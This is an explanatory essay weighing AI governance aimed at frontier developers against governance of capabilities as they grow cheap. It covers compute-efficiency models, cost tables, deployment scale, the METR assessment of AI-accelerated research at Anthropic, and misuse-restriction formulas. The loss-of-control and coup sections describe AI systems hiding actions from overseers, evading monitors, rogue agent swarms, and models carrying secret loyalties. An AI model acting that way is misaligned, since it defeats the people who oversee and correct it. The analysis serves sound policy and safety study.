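# Whether AI governance should track the largest frontier systems or the cheapest widespread capability

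## Frontier compute and the falling cost of a given capability

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company commitments that shape how organisations build, release and use artificial intelligence. Such rules need a way to identify the systems they cover, and computing power has become a common criterion because regulators can count it. Each year, developers put much more computing power into the most advanced systems, but they need less of it to reach any fixed level of ability.

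A regulator with the staff to watch only one thing well could watch the few companies that train the largest systems, or it could pick a dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, and watch for when a small group could afford it. If it follows only the companies, it may learn of the ability first but lose track of it as it spreads, while following only the price may leave it unprepared when a new system does something no earlier system could. The time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability can be short. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, that the best freely downloadable model trailed the closed leaders in cyber capabilities by six to seven months.

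### Training, running and releasing a model

The frontier means the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including any that a company has built but not yet released. Developers train these systems with a program that processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of the language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

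Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, which has brought large gains on hard problems in mathematics, software and science. The size of a deployment, meaning a trained model in operation, depends on how many copies run and how fast they work, so it can grow without a new training run. In November 2026 Jason Li, in a piece listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Existing law does little to regulate inference. Every compute-based regime that *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys attaches its duties to training compute, and none to inference.

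Algorithmic efficiency is how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. The name is slightly misleading, because better training data can raise it too. Open-weight models are those whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can still refuse a customer or add a safeguard, but it permanently loses both powers once it publishes the weights.

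### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of why the frontier advances while older capabilities get cheaper. It consists of two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on training, and the state of the hardware market determines how many operations the money buys:

b = f_h(i)

Here b is the compute budget in operations, and f_h is what they call hardware price performance. The developer's methods then turn those operations into a level of performance p:

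p = f_a(b)

The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Putting the first equation into the second gives

p = f_a(f_h(i))

so that performance depends on spending alone, once the hardware and the methods of the day are fixed.

Each year, a dollar buys more computing operations, and each operation yields more performance. This has two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of spending buys higher performance, which benefits the largest spenders along with everyone else. To illustrate the size of the access effect, Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

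An improvement that helps all developers in proportion has two equally large effects. Suppose a new method makes each operation worth g of the old ones. A developer who used to spend b operations can now get the same performance with b/g, or keep spending b and get the performance that used to take g × b. The standard term for g × b is effective compute, which Anson Ho uses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

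Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models using the transformer, the design behind today's systems, and the older LSTM design it replaced. In one of their comparisons, which Ho reproduces, the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. How far the pattern continues is uncertain, because the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, many orders of magnitude below the frontier.

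Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a strong access effect because it makes an existing capability much cheaper to copy. An early case, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But distillation has no performance effect at the frontier because, as Ho points out, a developer who already has the best model cannot use distillation to surpass it.

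### Who reaches a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues compare how three kinds of actor gain access to a capability X as compute efficiency improves: large compute investors, who are trying to advance the frontier; secondary actors, such as companies with a serious but limited training budget; and individuals, academics and small groups with very little compute. At the start, none of them can build a model with X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to build one first, then the secondary actor, and later an individual. Meanwhile, the large investor continues to advance. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's version for a general audience, the secondary actor reaches X just as the large investor reaches Y, a more dangerous capability.

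This makes it hard to choose what to monitor. If the model is right, a regulator who watches only frontier systems will usually see each new danger first, but the people who eventually misuse it may be using other systems.

The basic version assumes three things: each actor's spending stays constant, every actor gets each improvement at the same time, and nobody can use a model they did not train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending very fast. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. These companies have also become secretive about their methods, so improvements reach their competitors late. Both changes lengthen their lead. The lead shrinks when a company publishes the weights of an advanced model or a thief steals them, because the recipient then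 pays only for inference.

The leaders' advantage lasts only while more compute still improves performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then extra compute has given the leaders almost no improvement while everyone else caught up. Also, the p in the equations is a technical score, such as a model's error in predicting text, whereas a regulator cares about what the model can do in the world. A smooth rise in the score can bring a sudden new ability, and a few dangerous abilities may not need much compute. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as the type of biological tool that could matter for weapons. Training it took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took.

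### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. A capability first appears in a frontier model that took 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Each year after that, algorithmic efficiency triples, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and the largest training run grows fivefold.

| Years since first appearance | Operations needed for the capability | Cost of the capability | Operations in the frontier run | Cost of the frontier run |
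|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $100 million | 10²⁶ | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $24 million | 5 × 10²⁶ | $360 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $5.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | $1.3 billion |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $1.35 million | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | $4.6 billion |

By the third year, efficiency has tripled three times, so the computation required has fallen by a factor of 27, from 10²⁶ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Each dollar buys 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as many operations as before. The cost therefore falls by a factor of 27 × 1.4³, or about 74, to $1.35 million. Meanwhile, the frontier run has grown by a factor of 5³, or 125.

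These figures also show the performance effect. A developer who still has $100 million in the third year can buy about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, each worth 27 of the original ones. That is 74 times the original effective compute, the same factor by which the old capability became cheaper. The frontier company has gained far more effective compute because it also spends about 45 times as much money. Its latest run is more than 3,000 times the size of the run that would now reproduce the old capability.

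Only a few companies and perhaps some governments could pay $100 million for the capability. A small firm or a well-funded criminal group could pay $1.35 million, though it would also have to find the engineers and the data, which the example leaves out.

Two of the three assumed rates are close to current measurements. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It also reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, slightly faster than the example's 1.4. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to the dashboard, which is nearly the same rate as frontier costs in the example.

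Efficiency is much less certain, and tripling each year is on the cautious side of recent estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four measurements and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from roughly 1.5 to 7.5. One of the four comes from the cost of running models and another from image recognition, so the pooled figure is only partly about training language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with one another and got a central estimate of sixfold. Ho's best guess is now tenfold, and he gives 80% odds that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate of the group comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracked only the cheapest model yet to reach each level.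 The price of using a finished model is also falling, by five to ten times a year at a fixed benchmark score, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

These differences compound. If efficiency only doubles each year, the capability in the example costs about $4.6 million after three years. If it rises tenfold each year, the cost is about $36,000. At fiftyfold, it would be under $300, which is probably a reason not to extrapolate the highest estimates for long. Even in the slowest case, the cost falls by more than 95%.

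### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The policy analyst Helen Toner uses the same two trends to sort policy aims into two kinds. A chart in her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* shows the cost of training the best model rising over time, while the cost of matching each earlier level of performance falls. A frontier target concerns whatever systems are most advanced at the time. For example, someone who wants to know how quickly AI is approaching human-level ability across the board can concentrate on the largest and most expensive systems. A fixed-capability target concerns one set level of ability, whoever has it and however little it costs. Stopping novices from getting AI help to attack the power grid or make smallpox is a target of this kind, and it doesn't depend on which model is the largest this year.

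Toner uses a comparison with nuclear weapons to explain why fixed-capability targets are difficult. Governments can restrict the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb still takes a lot of uranium and a large enrichment plant. If the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking, inspectors would start by watching a few facilities and eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. She thinks AI is in that position, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She proposes treating this delay as an adaptation buffer, a period for building defences.

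The distinction is between policy aims, and one instrument can serve either. Toner gives the example of export controls on chips, which she considers useless for preventing someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier cluster. Rules on open-weight models could likewise delay the release of only the most advanced systems, or they could cover any model above a set level of dangerous ability, however small it is. The two aims require opposite changes to compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. At the rates in the example, a legislature would have to multiply that threshold by five every year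 to keep pace with the frontier, or cut it by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same capability. A threshold left at 10²⁵ would stop covering that capability shortly after the second year.

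## The case for governing the largest systems

Pilz and colleagues describe a pattern in which the largest spenders reach each new capability first, and they expect most dangerous capabilities to follow it. Overseeing the largest spenders can therefore address the most severe risks "at least for a time", provided that those risks come from the most capable models and from running them on a large scale.

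People who favour governing the largest systems think the gravest dangers require both the best model in existence and a great many copies of it. For now, only the leading developers can cause dangers of that kind. If a danger requires only one copy of a fairly good model, watching those developers provides little more than early warning.

### Few developers, in plain sight

The leading developers are also easy to find. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) pointed out that frontier training needs huge, expensive sites and a steady supply of the newest chips, so governments could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies in the world. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield thought that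 a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would be possible by 2030. The site would draw five gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

Oversight of this kind would cost most developers nothing, because start-ups and universities would never have to deal with the regulator. Only a few companies can attempt a frontier training run, and Belfield expected each to do so once or twice a year. For those companies, the cost of compliance would be small compared with what they were already spending.

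However, a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside can do. Even the developers may not know. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, a company may discover a dangerous ability only after releasing the model to the public. Inspectors would know which companies to visit, but what they learned would depend on what the law let them ask.

### What a large deployment adds

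Scale matters in training, and it matters again when the developer runs the finished model. Suppose that one copy needs 10¹³ operations per second. That is about right for a model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), at two operations per parameter and 50 tokens a second. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but in this kind of work it spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 10% of that. Each chip then runs ten copies:

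copies = chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / 10¹³ = 10 × chips

A company with a million chips can run about 10 million copies of an AI model, while someone with one eight-chip server can run about 80 copies of the same model. Every copy is equally skilled, but the company can do far more with them. If a job would take one copy a million days and divides perfectly into independent pieces, the company can finish it in under two and a half hours, while the server's owner needs 34 years.

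Few jobs divide so well. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speed-up from N workers when a fraction s of the job has to happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of the job is sequential, 80 copies finish it about 45 times as fast as one copy, and the company's 10 million copies finish it about 100 times as fast. The company therefore has 125,000 times as many copies but works only about twice as fast. If 0.01% of the job is sequential, the company works about 126 times as fast as the 80 copies. A large deployment therefore matters most for work that can be done in many places at once, such as listening to every phone call in a country, and least for work in which each step must wait for the one before.

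Cheaper inference does not close the gap by itself. If a new method cuts the computation per copy tenfold, the server runs 800 copies instead of 80 and the company runs 100 million instead of 10 million, so the ratio is unchanged. But some dangers may need only a fixed number of copies. If a plan takes 10,000, the owner of the server, with 80, is short by a factor of 125. The price of using a model of a given quality has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. If prices keep falling at that rate, the same money would buy enough copies in two to three years. Scale therefore protects people for longer when an attacker needs more copies than the defenders have than when an attacker needs only a fixed number.

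### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Such a system would have to be skilled enough to hide its actions or get past the people and software guarding it, and the largest developers would probably be the first to train one that skilled. They would also be running a very large number of copies of it on their own machines, and many of those copies would have access to the developers' code.

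Figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrate how hard it is to supervise large numbers of AI agents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. An automatic monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another monitor reads the records of finished work and flags about 100,000 of them each week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. These totals don't distinguish harmless blunders from anything worse, so they are weaker evidence that the agents are dangerous than that control already depends on software, because people see almost none of what the agents do.

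Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more alarmed than those figures alone would justify. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported his warning that rogue AI agents working in swarms could seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. He wants the industry to slow down. In PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The six-month figure is a forecast, and Amodei has financial reasons both to oppose and to favor a slowdown. It would reduce Anthropic's growth, but if every company slowed down together, it would also protect whichever company was ahead at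 the start.

Open-weight models could escape control too, and nobody can recall them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the subscription-funded blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this may not be the immediate problem. Nobody, including the big companies, currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists with downloaded models aren't undoing a working solution. If the big companies did find one, their aligned models would be about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give them time to warn people and prepare. Defenders would then keep the advantage, according to the essay. On this view, whether the leading companies succeed at alignment matters more than anything that happens to open models.

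The argument is strong while the leaders' own models remain unaligned, but weaker once they solve alignment. A warning helps only if somebody acts on it within the six months, and monitoring one company's servers does not stop a different model running on someone else's. A rogue system also wouldn't need to start with a million chips if it could break into other people's computers or earn money to rent them. Defenders with better models and far more copies might still contain it if they noticed in time.

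### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems can do some of the work of AI research. If they do enough of it, each model helps to build the next one sooner, and a company with a lead of a few months could extend it. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a 2023 footnote, writing that the leaders could deploy more and better automated researchers to improve their own compute efficiency. Someone with the same model and eight chips could run few automated researchers and almost none of the experiments they proposed.

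Models have become more skilled at research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But a test of skill doesn't show whether research inside a company is going faster.

The most direct evidence on that question is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

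The evaluators used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts a model's results on many tests onto one scale, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything they had seen, the evaluators judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

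The evaluators guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, the technology news site The Decoder had earlier reported that human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

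METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a regulator tracking only the size of training runs would have missed it. This suggests that regulators who target the frontier should cover the whole company, including the chips on which it runs its AI researchers.

The estimate is fragile in several ways. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work, and Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of them. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and one team member declined a job offer from the company. Most seriously,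 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust the evaluators' judgment.

Anthropic had released its own measurement seven weeks earlier, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. News coverage, such as Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on an automation scale proposed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to work without any human. More than 90% of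 the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and a person, and Claude did none of it entirely alone.

Claude graded its own work, on tasks that Anthropic had selected. A generous grader would inflate the share of tasks that Claude leads, but it could produce most of the rise since February only if it had become more generous. The rise may still exaggerate how abruptly the work changed, since "leads" is a cut-off and many tasks just below it could have crossed together. The share also doesn't measure how fast the work gets done, because the tasks that people still lead may be the ones that delay everything else. Still, this is better evidence than Anthropic offered in February, when its risk report relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly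 because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

### The gap between internal and public models

Frontier models that no customer has used affect the estimate of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. That reading fails once the internal models are included. Adding the most recent of them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The figure is rough, but the calculation of copies above makes a gap of that order plausible.

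It is unclear how far ahead the internal models are. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to them, and a company can be reluctant to disclose its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording wasn't false, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

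In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would come too late for this danger, because the company benefits from an automated researcher as soon as it starts using one.

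### Seizure of power by a small group

People who try to take over a country have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, because someone with a large enough AI workforce would no longer need the people who might refuse. A head of state could fill the army and the civil service with AI systems openly loyal to one person. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that a government later deploys. A small group could also keep the best systems to itself and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

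Eighty copies of a model could not staff a ministry, let alone an army. The plotters would need enough copies to replace a great many people, and a lead over anyone who might resist them. Anthropic foresees companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, according to The Decoder.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects rapid progress to create the conditions for "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors". He imagines a fully automated drone army obeying an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to question, and a surveillance system inferring the most private details of every citizen's life from widely available data. He has a commercial interest in how governments respond, and the leaders of a company like his would be among those able to attempt such a seizure.

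There is no completed case to study, so this argument relies on how past coups succeeded or failed and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Unlike the other arguments for a frontier target, it implies that cheap capability has a safety benefit. If the danger is that one group has far better AI than everyone else, wider access to strong models reduces that danger, even if it increases others.

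### Lasting military superiority for one state

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed a ban in a statement that Anthropic published, and ranked his two main concerns. The first is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to achieve permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. The second is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems.

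The primary concern is almost entirely about frontier systems. It depends on which state has the best systems and how many copies it can run, and much less on the price of last year's capability. Amodei considers it irrelevant whether such models have open weights. He thinks the most dangerous one may be a model that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its security ministry. The number of copies matters because armies and security services act across a whole territory at once, and that work is easy to divide among copies.

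The argument's weak point is its claim of a "permanent" lead. Amodei cites a warning from the US vice-president that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and an intelligence assessment that other powers' progress is challenging American advantages. Both suggest that rivals are advancing, but neither bears on whether a lead would last. To keep its lead, a state would have to continue pulling away, as automated research might allow, or use its temporary advantage to stop the others from catching up.

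Amodei recommends controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Accused of protecting Anthropic's business, he replies that he has never aimed to shield American AI companies from competition, as a ban on Chinese models would. His opposition to the ban is some evidence of good faith, but the measures he supports would also help his company, since chip controls hold back Chinese rivals and a crackdown on distillation protects the models Anthropic sells. The technology companies that signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models also had interests at stake. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate, which is a reason to judge these arguments on their merits.

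By September, according to Brinsa, Amodei was naming the acceleration of AI research as his first concern. Like the fear of a Chinese lead, this is a concern about the frontier, but fear of runaway research is a reason to slow down rather than hurry. A country can act on both concerns only if its lead is long enough that it can give some of it up and still stay ahead.

### Short leads and quick followers

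A lead of about six months may seem too short to base a policy on. Amodei concedes that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's. By the time a legislature has written rules for five companies, a sixth may have an equally capable model and be unwilling to cooperate.

Supporters of a frontier target can reply that the published lag understates the leaders' advantage. It compares models on the market, so the real lead also includes the time a company keeps its best model to itself. A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. If a company really is improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-month lead represents what used to be a year's progress. Pilz and colleagues note that in direct contests, such as trading and litigation, a small advantage in performance can bring a disproportionate reward, a point that would also apply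 to war.

Efficient methods are a more serious threat to the case. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power, and he acknowledges that significant algorithmic improvements, or ways to spread training across many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling. METR's finding that training compute did not drive the recent acceleration gives reason to doubt his assumption. Methods are also easier for rivals to copy than data centres, because engineers can take them to a new job.

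Two things slow this down. Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggested. Companies also keep their methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues found that new ideas increasingly spread only through leaks, staff who change companies, and parallel discovery. But secrecy also makes the regulator's job harder. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The material that METR could not describe publicly included its estimates of algorithmic progress. Withholding such details may lengthen the leaders' advantage, but it also keeps the public from checking how fast the leaders are progressing.

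### Whether oversight entrenches the leaders

Critics also worry that oversight of a few companies will entrench them. Pilz and colleagues describe how a leader can stay dominant even after losing its technical advantage, by building its model into products that customers find hard to leave, using early profits to achieve economies of scale, or shutting out smaller competitors. Regulation could add another barrier. A safety review that is a minor burden for a leader could put a challenger out of business, and officials who deal with the same five companies for years may come to share those companies' view of the industry.

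Belfield's proposals would give the government considerable power over who competes. Companies that refused oversight could not amass large numbers of the newest chips, and regulators might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance. He also explores a single US-led partnership that would carry out frontier training for a group of allies. He thinks it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or individual states. Anyone who takes *AI-Enabled Coups* seriously will be wary of such a partnership because it would put the best systems under one chain of command.

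Some critics see competition from open-weight models as the best protection. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes this view and accepts that a company may give away a model to increase demand for something else it sells. If customers switch to the free model, the article argues, they have judged that the frontier models are not worth the extra price. This is a good answer to a company that simply dislikes losing customers, but it is less helpful with the dangers in this section, because the price customers will pay for a model doesn't reflect the harm it could do to other people.

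Supporters of oversight reply that cost is already a far higher barrier than regulation. Belfield argues that if a frontier run costs billions of dollars, no start-up, university or open-source group can attempt one, so a rule that applies only to such runs excludes nobody who could have competed. This holds only while the rule is limited to the largest runs. To limit favouritism, Amodei would let the government block a model only on grounds of cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research, with protections against arbitrary decisions. He would also let authorised private organisations carry out the tests.

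It also matters who sees the results. If only the company and one government agency do, oversight gives them an advantage over everyone else. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a problem that a legal right of access would largely remove. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena the full assessment now.

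## The case for governing capability as it becomes cheap

Watching the leading companies does little to stop someone who wants to shut down a hospital's computers, because that person needs only one copy of a fairly good model. It hardly matters how far the frontier has moved beyond that model. The danger begins when a model with the necessary skill becomes affordable, which the access effect implies will eventually happen.

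People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some want to keep the ability away from dangerous people for as long as possible. Others expect it to spread whatever governments do, and would rather use the time before then to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive.

### When a dangerous ability becomes affordable

A small group can use a model without training one. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan points out that several hundred dollars buys access to frontier models that perform at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. The companies that sell this access can cut customers off, but they can't stop someone who runs an equally good model on their own hardware, so the date to worry about is when running such a model becomes cheap.

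Some dangerous capabilities are cheap from the start. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built it from public data and software. Someone would still have to make and spread one of these chemicals to use it as a weapon, but monitoring large data centres would not have detected the computation.

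Low cost matters because it increases the number of people who could attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. Suppose that exactly one in a million does, that N people have some means of mass killing, and that having the means is unrelated to having the motive. The chance that at least one of the N would use it is

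1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If one person in a million would carry out an attack given the means, the chance of at least one attacker among 1,000 specialists with the means is about 0.1%. Among a million people it is 63%, and among 100 million there would be about 100 attackers. Better screening or mental health care might halve the share of people with such motives. That would reduce the chance among a million people from 63% to 39%, but it would still leave about 50 attackers among 100 million. The one-in-a-million rate is a guess, and real attackers also need patience and competence, but a lower rate would only mean that the ability has to spread further before an attack becomes likely.

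### Restricting access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep capable AI hackers and virologists away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their plan has three parts:

- Compute security means tracking where advanced chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors, partly through features built into the chips' firmware.
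- Information security means protecting the weights of dangerous models from thieves and leakers.
- AI security means technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

The plan needs all three because each leaves a gap. A group that can't get the chips to train a model might steal one or, if it can't do that, pay for access.

They prefer restriction to open competition between attackers and defenders because they think attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. A new virus, for example, could infect a great many people before anyone has a vaccine. They would therefore draw a red line at publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills. They address the race between great powers elsewhere in the paper, so these controls are worth having only if they stop smaller groups.

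Anderljung and Hazell are more selective. They divide misuse into stages: someone acquires the capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and then others respond. They generally prefer to intervene late, because by then people know more about what is happening. For example, a question about the best way to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, and the model often can't distinguish the two. They think restricting capabilities is warranted when later measures are insufficient, when the potential harm is large, and when a restriction can target misuse without blocking much else. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition, since no one can do much once a missile is on its way.

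They also give a formula for judging a restriction, which multiplies two ratios:

Value Ratio = (misuses / uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

The product of the Value Ratio and the Targetedness Ratio is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it loses, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1. Suppose a model answers 10 million legitimate questions about viruses a year, worth $10 each, and 10 questions from would-be attackers. Each attacker's question has a small chance of contributing to an outbreak, and its expected harm is $100 million. The Value Ratio is the total expected harm of $1 billion divided by the total legitimate value of $100 million, or 10. A filter blocks 80% of the attackers' questions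 and 2% of the legitimate ones, a ratio of 40. Blocking a legitimate question loses its full value, but blocking an attacker's question prevents only half the harm, because some attackers find the answer elsewhere. The Targetedness Ratio is therefore 40 × 0.5, or 20, and the product is 200. The filter prevents $400 million of harm a year and costs $2 million.

Restricting one model is less useful when people can easily get an equivalent one. Suppose an equally skilled model becomes free to download. Nearly all the attackers will take the trouble to switch, so blocking one prevents perhaps 0.1% of the harm, and the filter now prevents only $800,000 of harm. If blocked students and scientists just give up, the filter still costs $2 million, and the product falls from 200 to 0.4 even though the filter is as accurate as before. If the legitimate users switch as well, the filter costs less but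 still prevents very little harm.

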